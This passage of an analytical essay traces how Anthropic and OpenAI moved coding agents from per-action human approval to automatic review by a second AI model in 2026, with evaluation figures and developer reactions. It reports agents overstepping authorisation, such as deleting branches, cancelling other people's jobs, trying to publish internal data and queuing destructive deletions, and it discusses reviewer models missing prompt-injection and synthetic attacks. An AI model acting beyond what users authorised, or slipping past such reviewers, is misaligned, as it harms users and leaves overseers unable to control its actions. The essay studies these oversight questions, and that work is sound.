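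OpenAI found much the same behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by prompts switched to OpenAI's bypass mode (Full Access), wrote rules that were too broad, or approved commands they did not fully understand. In the company's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command that began with "python". One person's settings let Codex start another copy of itself with all checks off. These users worked at an AI company, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't fully explain their choices.

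*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but allows whatever code that file contains to run. Keeping the prompts is therefore not enough if people cannot tell what they are approving. The reports do not show how often bypass mode causes harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

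### Payment agents in financial services

Approval requirements have also loosened outside software, though the evidence is thinner. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that gradually relaxed their agents' confirmation requirements, and presents this "authority creep" as one of the dominant failures in practice. Its source for the example is a single article in a publication for lawyers, Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*.

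Rhea Saxena of the Responsible AI Institute, which produced the TrustX framework for sorting agents by risk, describes a pattern among agents that handle transactions and payments. At first, the agent flagged anomalies, recommended a response and waited for a person to act. Firms then relaxed the confirmation requirements because the agent had proved reliable, raised the limits on what it could do alone because the business case was clear, and connected it to more services as they approved new uses. Eighteen months after the cautious pilot, the agent had far more authority, but the firm still supervised it as it had at the start. Saxena writes that no one made a bad decision along the way, and that no one ever decided to give the agent that much authority.

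This closely resembles the AutoNorms account of air defence, in which a series of practical changes gave people a new role that no one chose. But Saxena draws on about a year of conversations with banks and payment networks, names no firm and gives no figures. The article also promotes the institute's own tool, which is meant to prevent this failure by requiring a new assessment when an agent gains authority. It is plausible testimony about several firms, but it cannot show how common the pattern is. Joshi and colleagues' paper repeats Saxena's account, so it is not separate confirmation.

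The example also differs from coding in who loosened the controls. A developer who adds an allow-rule does so for their own convenience and usually knows they have done it. In Saxena's account, the firm loosened the controls through several reasonable approvals, and no single person had to consider their combined effect.

### Who sets the level of autonomy?

Anthropic's February study describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. That is fair, but their influence is unequal, and the supplier helps shape all three.

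Anthropic concedes part of this in the study, noting that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. In a footnote, it adds that the default pushed new users towards supervising by approval, so some of the observed shifts may reflect the product's design. A product that started in a more permissive mode would have produced a different curve, perhaps with no rise. Anthropic still relied on the shift when it advised lawmakers not to require approval of every action.

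Design can also change the number of approvals without any change in users' trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox still limited what the agent could reach, so counting approvals alone would overstate the loss of human control. Some of that control had moved from the moment of action to limits set beforehand, as in the dispute over air defence systems.

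Suppliers also decide which alternatives people have. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and the coding product Cursor both offer modes that skip all approvals, and Copilot's has the same "YOLO" nickname as the one in Codex. These similarities suggest that suppliers copied one another, though they could have responded to the same complaints independently.

Organisations that deploy agents can also change which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs. Its operators kept approval as the default but refined the rules after using the system. Agents may edit files in a user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter the agent's own permissions. Submitting a job always requires approval. These rules resemble Codex's 2025 default more than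 Claude Code's original one.

Users still influence how much autonomy agents have. Most Claude Code users did not keep approving shell commands one by one, although that was the default. Unlike the pension savers' default, it kept interrupting them. Some delegation also reflects skill, since the June study found that people with more expertise in the task got more work out of each instruction, with about 12 agent actions per prompt in expert sessions and five in novice ones.

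Users' preferences are harder to infer from their clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and recommend that permission systems not treat it as a stable preference. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers some support. It compared step-by-step approval and automated review with rules that people wrote in advance, in an experiment where 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants who could write rules mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Their rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

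The model influences its own autonomy by stopping to ask. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, and to get approval or confirmation before acting only 11% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the model may not stop at the right moments. The company trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and OpenAI trained Operator to ask before important steps, so these stops partly reflect the developer's design even when no permission setting requires them.

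By mid-2026, suppliers had set the defaults and the available choices, and many users had moved from those defaults towards less supervision. This does not show that they thought less supervision was proper. In October 2025 the programmer Simon Willison gave a talk to coding-agent enthusiasts with a section called "Why you should always use --dangerously-skip-permissions". In the written version, *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025), he said he got enormous value from agents with few restrictions but was deeply concerned about the risks. The section title is a joke that relies on everyone knowing that the official advice is the opposite.

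In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of practitioners also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one full administrative control over a computer. People may not configure their agents to match these stated limits, but the responses suggest that bypass mode had become common even though people would not readily defend using it everywhere. Some employers openly treated it as a problem. Gusto, a payroll and human resources software company, adopted automatic review because, according to Anthropic, permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely.

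## March to July 2026: a second AI model takes over approval

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the popularity of bypass modes by moving approval from the user to a second AI model. Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex about a month later. According to Anthropic's *What's new* (2026), auto mode reached individual Pro accounts in May and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms in June. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. Through July, both companies left automatic review off unless a user or administrator turned it on.

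### From request to refusal

Most actions never reach the reviewer in either product. Auto mode still applies narrow allow-rules, such as one for running the project's tests, but it suspends broad ones like the Python rule. Anthropic explains that the commands most capable of causing damage would otherwise skip review. A user who had pre-approved nearly everything under manual approval could therefore face more checks after switching to auto mode.

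Anthropic's reviewer, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, mainly checks shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is no, it reviews the same action again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer is final.

In Codex, the sandbox first determines which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer receives only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, including requests to open a new website. A few requests, such as permission to control a desktop application, still go to the user.

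The two reviewers work from different evidence. OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and tool output, which Anthropic withholds from its own. OpenAI's reviewer does not see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing facts. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool output made its reviewer worse at spotting overreach. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

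In both products, the agent receives a reason for each refusal and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. Codex tells the agent to stop and ask the user if no safer route exists. It also interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. After repeated refusals, Claude Code brings back permission prompts, but at launch it ended the run if the agent was working unattended.

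### A written standard of acceptable autonomy

The reviewer needs a standard to judge actions by, and both companies wrote one in ordinary English. Anthropic's had more than twenty blocking rules at launch, in four groups:

- **Destroy or exfiltrate.** The agent may not cause irreversible loss or send internal data outside, for example by overwriting a project's shared history or deleting cloud storage in bulk.
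- **Degrade security.** It may not turn off logging, install lasting access to a machine or change its own permissions.
- **Cross trust boundaries.** It may not run code from outside projects, hunt for passwords and access tokens, or send data to a service the user never named.
- **Bypass review or affect others.** It may not push changes straight to a project's main branch, release software to live systems, or alter shared resources and jobs it did not create.

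Some of these rules prevent obvious damage, but others come from professional custom. The objection in the launch rules, which Willison published, to pushing a change straight to the main branch was that it bypasses review by colleagues, even though the change itself may be good. Anthropic had taken a procedural norm from software teams and applied it to agents.

Under the policy, the reviewer also treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The branch deletion was blocked under this rule because "clean up old branches" names neither the branches nor the shared server. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block that too, because the job might belong to someone else. Even "can we fix this?" counts as a question,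 not an instruction to act.

According to later documentation from Anthropic, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The user must therefore name a destructive action to authorise it, though a vague request can cover ordinary, reversible work.

OpenAI's policy overlaps with much of Anthropic's. It targets leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. The overlap could reflect copying, though both companies were also dealing with similar accidents.

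Unlike usage figures, these policies are evidence of what the two companies considered proper. Almost everyone agrees that an agent should do only what its user has authorised, but the companies that sell agents are working out what counts as authorisation through policies like these, much as the agencies behind the drone strikes worked out what counted as "near certainty".

### Who can read and change the policy

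OpenAI publishes its default policy in Codex's public code repository. Anthropic gives users a command that prints its rules. The instructions for interpreting a user's consent are part of a fixed template that is the same for everyone.

Claude Code users can add rules in plain language, replace Anthropic's lists altogether, and name the company servers and storage that the reviewer should trust. Administrators can add rules that developers cannot delete, but a developer's exception can still override an administrator's ordinary block. In May, Anthropic added hard blocks, which neither an exception nor the user's stated wishes can override. In Codex, a business can replace the part of the policy that concerns its own organisation, and its version takes precedence over an individual's.

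The companies can also change the standard for everyone who keeps the built-in rules. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes from June, lists new blocks on commands that discard unfinished work without the user's request. The same update stopped agents from dismantling cloud infrastructure unless the user had asked them to dismantle that specific set of resources.

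Other changes loosened the policy. In March, Anthropic gave pushing straight to the main branch as an example of a banned action, but by November it listed such pushes among the actions allowed by default. Administrators could still require a permission prompt for them, but they had to add the rule themselves, so a team that relied on the ban would have needed to notice its removal.

### The first results

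Both companies tested their reviewers before recommending them widely. They used different kinds of cases, so the figures do not show which reviewer is better.

| Company and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real tool calls by its staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic: 52 real overreaching actions | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
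| OpenAI: real requests to leave the sandbox | Approved 99.1% |
| OpenAI: synthetic overreach | Caught 90.3% |
| OpenAI: synthetic attacks using planted instructions | Caught 99.3% |

The most informative figure is the 17%, which Anthropic called "the honest number". It represents about nine missed actions out of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed and cannot show whether the model does better or worse than a person.

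The miss rate also reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. On its own, the quick first stage missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks about twentyfold and raised the miss rate to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misapplied the rule about vague requests, wrongly concluding that the user had agreed to it. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness directly in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as clearing out old branches or cancelling jobs, in simulated environments and checked each change the agent attempted against a list of what the user had authorised. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the unauthorised changes. In branch clean-up, the task Anthropic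 had used to illustrate its policy, it let through 17 of 22.

Ji and colleagues caution that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one agent model, with auto mode as it stood in April. A fairer comparison is with their bypass mode results on the same tasks. The agent completed 29.7% safely in bypass mode and 32.8% in auto mode. The reviewer added little protection for ambiguous requests like these, even though the written policy addresses them directly.

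Trębacz and colleagues measured OpenAI's 99.1% on requests that users had already approved, so the figure is the rate at which the reviewer agreed with people. They also found that some people approved commands they did not fully understand, so the reviewer could agree with a user and still be wrong. For the safety tests, they used synthetic cases because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

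Their illustration of 10,000 actions shows how much of the decision-making moved away from the user:

1. Codex carried out 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, where neither a person nor the reviewer checked them.
2. The other 720 went to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven.
4. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

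The user therefore faced three interruptions instead of 720. The illustration does not include the number of mistakes among the 713 approvals. As a rough estimate, if all seven refusals were correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach, as it did in the synthetic tests, it would have missed slightly less than one overreaching action, or about 75 per million actions. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the missed actions do, which could range from contacting a harmless website to deleting a customer's data. The estimate excludes anything that went wrong inside the sandbox.

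### Whether a model's approval is human control

The companies mainly argue that approval fatigue had already undermined manual approval and was pushing people into bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues add that training an agent to complete tasks encourages it to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to judge the action, so it is also easier to test.

This argument is strong for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, because they gain a check, but weaker for people who read their approval prompts. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The company intended the mode for people who were bypassing checks and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the trouble. It warned that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

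The balance therefore depends on whether users of automatic review had previously bypassed approval or answered prompts. By late April, Auto-review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the models processed. Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many of these users came from each group.

Another objection to automatic review is that the person no longer needs to understand what the agent is about to do, and better accuracy would not change that. Under manual approval, a person agrees to a particular action, whereas in automatic review a model infers from the person's earlier words whether they have agreed. The person can still direct the agent and interrupt it. But Bode and Watts hold that an operator must be able to judge the particular attack, and by that standard this kind of approval would not count as human control.

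Wood's argument about weapons suggests that people can also exercise control through limits they set in advance. This works well for a company that writes its own rules and names the systems its agents may access. It works less well for a user who accepts the built-in policy without reading it, because Anthropic or OpenAI then sets most of the limits and so takes over some of the user's control.

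A user's explicit approval may not be enough to let an action run either. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. In Claude Code, a user must leave auto mode and answer a permission prompt to get past a hard block. These limits may prevent serious mistakes, including the user's own, but they also mean that the reviewer sometimes enforces the supplier's standard against the wishes of the user it stands in for.

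Willison objected on launch day that protections based on AI are unpredictable by nature. He preferred a sandbox, which applies the same limits every time. OpenAI concedes that Auto-review gives up this predictability to weigh context. A sandbox cannot weigh context, as the branch example showed. The two methods cover different failures, and OpenAI uses both.

OpenAI (2026) reported that its administrators required Codex to run inside the sandbox and that staff could not override this. The administrators also blocked some websites and kept logs of approval decisions. When security software flagged something unusual, another AI agent examined the logs and sent its analysis to the security team. OpenAI's experience with Auto-review therefore comes from a setting with several other safeguards, which a developer working alone may not have.

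Trębacz and colleagues warned users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. OpenAI's testers had found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have stopped, and the company did not offer it as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues called the mode "a compromise on multiple fronts" and hoped agents could eventually have the same permissions as employees. In a footnote, they suggested this might happen "as soon as late-2026".

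Automatic review had become routine inside Anthropic by July. At a conference that month, Willison asked two members of the Claude Code team how the company ran the tool safely. They answered that "almost every single person uses auto mode". Because they offered this as a reason to consider the company's practice safe, the reply is evidence that they saw auto mode as proper as well as common. But they were only two people, speaking for their own product, and their reply is weak evidence of what developers elsewhere considered proper.

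## August to December 2026: automatic review becomes a default

Developers outside Anthropic were soon working in auto mode too, many without having chosen it. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By the end of September, new sessions on every plan started in auto mode, and in October the company announced that most of its Claude apps, which non-programmers also use, would do the same.

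### How the default changed

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Early July | Anthropic renames manual approval from "default" to "Manual" in Claude Code's menus |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces the new default and stops charging subscribers on the affected plans for the reviewing model |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 19 September | Anthropic largely stops charging Enterprise, API and cloud-platform customers for the reviewing model |
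| 25 to 28 September | Sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, start in auto mode on every plan |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans will follow the next week |

Anthropic extended the default on 25 September to people who use Claude through other companies' cloud platforms or have turned off usage reporting, and on 28 September to every plan and provider, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Its documentation links the wider default to version 2.1.283, which probably dates from 25 September, because that day's notes list the reversal of a change made in 2.1.282.

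Before the July renaming, listed in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, anyone who looked through the modes saw manual approval named "default" and may have taken that as a recommendation. The renaming itself may have been routine cleanup.

Anthropic moved existing users who had never chosen a mode to auto mode and showed them a notice. Those who had saved another mode as their personal default kept it, and Claude Code showed them a one-time prompt with the option to switch.

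Anthropic's case for automatic review was strongest for people who bypassed all checks, yet developers who had saved bypass mode as their default could decline the offer and keep bypassing them. Meanwhile, anyone who read every prompt and had never changed the settings lost those prompts unless they switched back. The change did add protection for a large group in between. These developers had stayed in manual approval but written rules that allowed almost any command, and auto mode suspends those rules.

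Users can return to manual approval with one keyboard shortcut, and switching back to auto mode is just as easy. According to Anthropic's September documentation, Claude Code's prompts for shell commands now include an answer that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Users therefore get the option to stop these prompts each time one appears.

Administrators could set a different starting mode for their whole organisation, which people could still change during a session, or they could remove auto mode altogether. Nothing changed for Team customers whose administrator had already set a starting mode. Enterprise, API and cloud-platform customers had about six more weeks before the change, which Anthropic described as time for administrators to review it. Anthropic also stopped a project's own settings file from starting terminal sessions in auto or bypass mode, so a published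 project can't turn off a stranger's permission prompts that way.

The reviewing model uses extra computing on each action it checks, so if the price had not changed, the new default would have raised customers' costs without their asking for it. Making the review free also removed one reason to return to the previous setting.

Anthropic kept changing what the default allowed. In October it introduced mods, which are plug-ins that can alter how Claude Code behaves. Since 9 November, according to Anthropic's release notes, mods that Claude writes during a session in auto or bypass mode turn on without the user's confirmation. Someone who accepted auto mode in August was therefore working under somewhat different permissions by November. Other changes added checks. Since 23 September, the reviewer has also examined read-only and sandboxed shell commands wherever the review runs on Anthropic's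 servers.

A bug fix can remove a check on what an agent may do. Claude Code can control the Chrome browser through an Anthropic extension that checks whether the agent may act on each site. In September, Anthropic made the extension skip this check for actions the reviewer had approved, which fixed an error that appeared when a website redirected the browser.

On 29 September Anthropic extended auto mode to some unattended sessions, which run from scripts with nobody present to answer a prompt. On 16 October it partly reversed this change, returning these sessions to manual approval on outside cloud platforms, on fresh installations and where users had turned off usage reporting. Anthropic gave no reason in its notes. On 4 November it made automatic review the default for new agents in a different product, its setup tool for building agents on Anthropic's platform. A developer who accepts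 that setting passes it on to whoever uses the agent.

### What 1,053 testers caught

The main evidence for the August change was the study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. A research vendor ran the study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command. Anthropic then compared their answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

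The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
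| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using auto mode and human approval together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The 5% figure is imprecise because it is based on six refusals, but it gives no sign that routine approval made up for the model's misses.

The study also found that testers who had answered few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Approval fatigue cannot explain this, which casts doubt on the idea that it was the main problem. These testers may have found the commands hard to read, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The study's design does not separate these explanations. The right remedy depends on the cause, because fewer prompts would help tired users but confused users would need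 clearer ones.

Real developers probably catch more than 13.6%, because their own code is at stake. But to match auto mode they would need to catch more than six times the share that the testers did, so the artificial setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap on commands like these.

The choice of commands is a more serious limit. The tester study used "clearly dangerous" commands, but Anthropic's earlier tests and those of Ji and colleagues found auto mode weak on commands that are dangerous only because the user did not agree to them. In such cases the user knows what they meant by "clean up old branches", while the reviewer has to guess. A person might do much better there than on a destructive command that has nothing to do with their request. The study therefore compares people and the model on the kind of danger where knowing the user's intent matters least.

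### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how harmful the agent's action was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for it. On the harm scale, 0 was a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

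Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages describe flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose that each mode had a million sessions, that 63 in each contained serious unrequested harm, and that the safety systems flagged all of these. If the systems also raised 937 false alarms under manual approval and 2,562 under auto mode, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each group or the share of all sessions that its systems flagged, either of which would help to assess this possibility.

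The groups may also have differed before grading. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the people using it had chosen it. They may have been more experienced, or have used it for less dangerous work and kept manual approval for live databases, as Anthropic recommended. Either difference would make auto mode look safer than it was.

The 2.4% also depends on how accurately the grading model identified explicit requests. In Anthropic's earlier analysis, most of the reviewer's misses came from wrongly deciding that the user had agreed to an action. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have counted some of auto mode's failures as harm the user had asked for and left them out. People could have tested this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each had used.

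The comparison is still useful because, unlike the tester study, it comes from real work. The difference is in the same direction as in that study, but its size deserves little weight.

### Outside tests

Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic before the change. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public.

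Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Anthropic had used to make its improvements, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvements work against new attacks. Anthropic warned that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points.

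Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. The consequences would have included data theft and financial fraud.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
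| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's automatic reviewer adds, because the three Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer. If each model faced all 720 attempts, an average attack success rate of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test suggests that Claude was the harder target. OpenAI's reviewer had a more measurable effect, cutting successful attacks by about two-thirds.

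The comparison between companies also has limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made them more or less effective against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before Anthropic published the results.

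Anthropic's own records include a few successes. In one case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode blocked both. These cases show that the reviewer can prevent serious mistakes, but not how often it does.

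All of this evidence concerns Claude Code, as Anthropic noted in October when it announced the extension to its other apps. It said it had used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products. Some findings may carry over, since the injection tests included browser tasks. The tester study carries over less well. Someone asking an assistant to send a message or rearrange a calendar may understand a permission prompt much better than a developer understands eight lines of shell code, and so may lose more when the prompt disappears.

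### As safe as an average user

Anthropic said it had spent months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". In March, it had mainly compared auto mode with bypass mode and acknowledged that careful reviewers might be worse off with auto mode. By August, it had mostly dropped careful users from the comparison, though the announcement still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

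In one sense, existing practice became the standard, because automatic review had to match the care that people happened to take when answering prompts. A company's test for its own product is not a formal rule, so this case does not meet the baseline test, but the reasoning is similar.

In the air defence case, Bode and Watts inferred that armed forces had come to regard the operator's reduced role as good enough. Anthropic, by contrast, presented the approval of 97% of prompts as a failure. It still used people's performance under those conditions as the point of comparison, so a practice can evidently become a baseline without anyone thinking it proper.

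Anthropic's best defence is that a default should be judged by what happens when people use it. Manual approval depends on someone reading every command carefully, and most customers did not. If Anthropic had kept manual approval as the default until a model could match the most careful developers, everyone else would have continued with what its data suggest was weaker protection. People who do read every prompt can quickly switch back to manual approval, and their employers can make it the starting mode.

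The comparison with the average user is a good reason to prefer auto mode to the old default, but a weaker reason to think auto mode is safe enough, because it sets no minimum standard. If people became more careless, a worse reviewer would pass the same test. A company could add a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of irreversible mistakes per million actions, but it would then have to state openly how much harm it would accept.

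Anthropic's own design also partly shaped the average user's behaviour. Claude Code had requested approval for so many harmless actions that users came to approve them out of habit, and Anthropic then compared the new system with that habit. A different design could have provided a stronger comparison. Anthropic's documentation describes a way to reduce interruptions without a reviewing model, by combining manual approval with a sandbox in which commands run without prompts. The published tests did not include this option, so although they show that automatic review did better than frequent prompts, they do not establish that it was the best available replacement.

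The 13.6% refusal rate is also an average, and individual testers may differ. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the rate could mean that everyone notices about one in seven, or that one person in seven notices nearly all of them. Hardly anyone loses by giving up the prompts in the first case, but a careful minority loses a reliable check in the second. That loss might still be small for obvious dangers, since auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused. It could be larger for ambiguous requests, which the study did not cover.

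Anthropic also had commercial reasons to prefer the new default. It reported that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers submitted about 25% more code changes for review, and that the mode made its newer models more practical for tasks lasting hours. Heavier users may have been the first to adopt auto mode, so the 25% is not a reliable measure of its effect. The commercial incentive is a reason to seek the missing session counts and an independent repetition of the tester study, though it does not make the safety results wrong.

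### How developers responded

Several developers welcomed the change in its first days. Ahmed (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, called the old prompts "security theater" and cited his own list of pre-approved commands as proof that he had taken part in it. Hightower (2026) described manual review as "human approval roulette", especially when a command was eight unreadable lines long.

Their language is consistent with the change that Bode and Huelss described, in which leaving an automated task to a person comes to look reckless. In March, Anthropic had called manual approval a safe default. By mid-August, these developers were writing as if a responsible person would be glad to give it up. Hightower relied on Anthropic's figures from the week before, so his reaction partly shows how quickly the company's argument spread, and is weaker evidence that developers had reached the same view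 on their own.

Hightower also complained that responsibility for safety had moved away from the approval prompt, but most teams had not adapted their other safeguards to match. He gave no figures. The concern is plausible because a team that relied on prompts may have postponed other precautions, such as restricting which passwords an agent can use, and the default can change before anyone revisits that decision.

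Jeroen Vonk, a Dutch blogger, had moved all his own work to auto mode by June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) he distinguished choosing the mode from getting it by default. When he switched it on himself, he knew what it did and accepted the blame if something went wrong. A default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it". He did not think this made auto mode a bad idea, but he wanted to configure it himself.

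His point about blame matters for the propriety test. Colleagues can ask a developer who had an accident in bypass mode why they turned the checks off, but a developer who had one in auto mode can answer that they used the default setting. Unless the employer has set a stricter rule, the supplier, rather than the developer, is then expected to justify that setting.

Willison's objection from March, that AI-based protection is unpredictable, also still applies after the August results. If a reviewer blocks 89% of dangerous commands, a developer can't know in advance which ones it will miss.

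### Codex still asks the user

OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code's close competitor, moved only part of the way toward Anthropic's default, which suggests that OpenAI did not fully share Anthropic's conclusion. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommended in September that people start most tasks with "Ask for approval". In this mode, Codex still asks the user for approval, but only before leaving the project folder or using the internet.

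According to the same guide, people who use the ChatGPT desktop app must enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it from a menu. Enabling it does not change any existing chat. The app warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and links to an explanation of the risks. By contrast, Anthropic's automatic review is on unless people opt out.

*Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, a technical blog post from 31 August, reports that OpenAI retired a policy called `untrusted` on 20 August, six days after Claude Code's default changed. The policy had asked the user before running any command that altered something, even when the sandbox already limited the damage. Sessions that still request it now stop with an error, and teams that want to be asked before a particular command runs, such as one that sends code to a server, must write a rule for it. At about the same time, OpenAI made its sandbox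 stricter on Linux and Windows, so that it blocks access to any location whose permissions it cannot determine.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Automatic review | Ask for approval |
| Ordinary edits inside the project | Run without review | Run without review |
| Commands that need internet access | Reviewing model decides | User decides |
| Sandbox | Optional | On, with no internet access |
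| Cost of automatic review | Usually free | Can count towards the user's usage |
| A prompt before every change | Available as Manual mode | Retired, except through specific rules |
| Administrators' control | Can set the starting mode or remove auto mode | Can restrict who or what reviews requests |

For folders without version control, OpenAI recommends a read-only mode in which the agent needs approval to change anything. OpenAI also requires approval when a connected app marks an action as destructive.

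Both products now let an agent change files inside a project without asking about each edit, which is a substantial similarity. In early 2025, both companies' coding agents asked by default. Neither company now presents approval of every step as the normal way to work, and both treat the project folder as a place where an agent can act freely. This is reasonable evidence of a shared standard, at least among suppliers. The similar timing in August does not show that OpenAI copied Anthropic, since Codex had already stopped asking about ordinary edits a year earlier.

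Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what should happen when an agent tries to act outside that area. Anthropic lets a model decide and leaves the sandbox optional, while OpenAI keeps the sandbox on and asks a person. OpenAI's approach produces far fewer prompts than Claude Code's old default because most actions never leave the sandbox, which may help explain why Anthropic had more need to replace the human reviewer. Both companies offered automatic review, but only Anthropic had made it the default.

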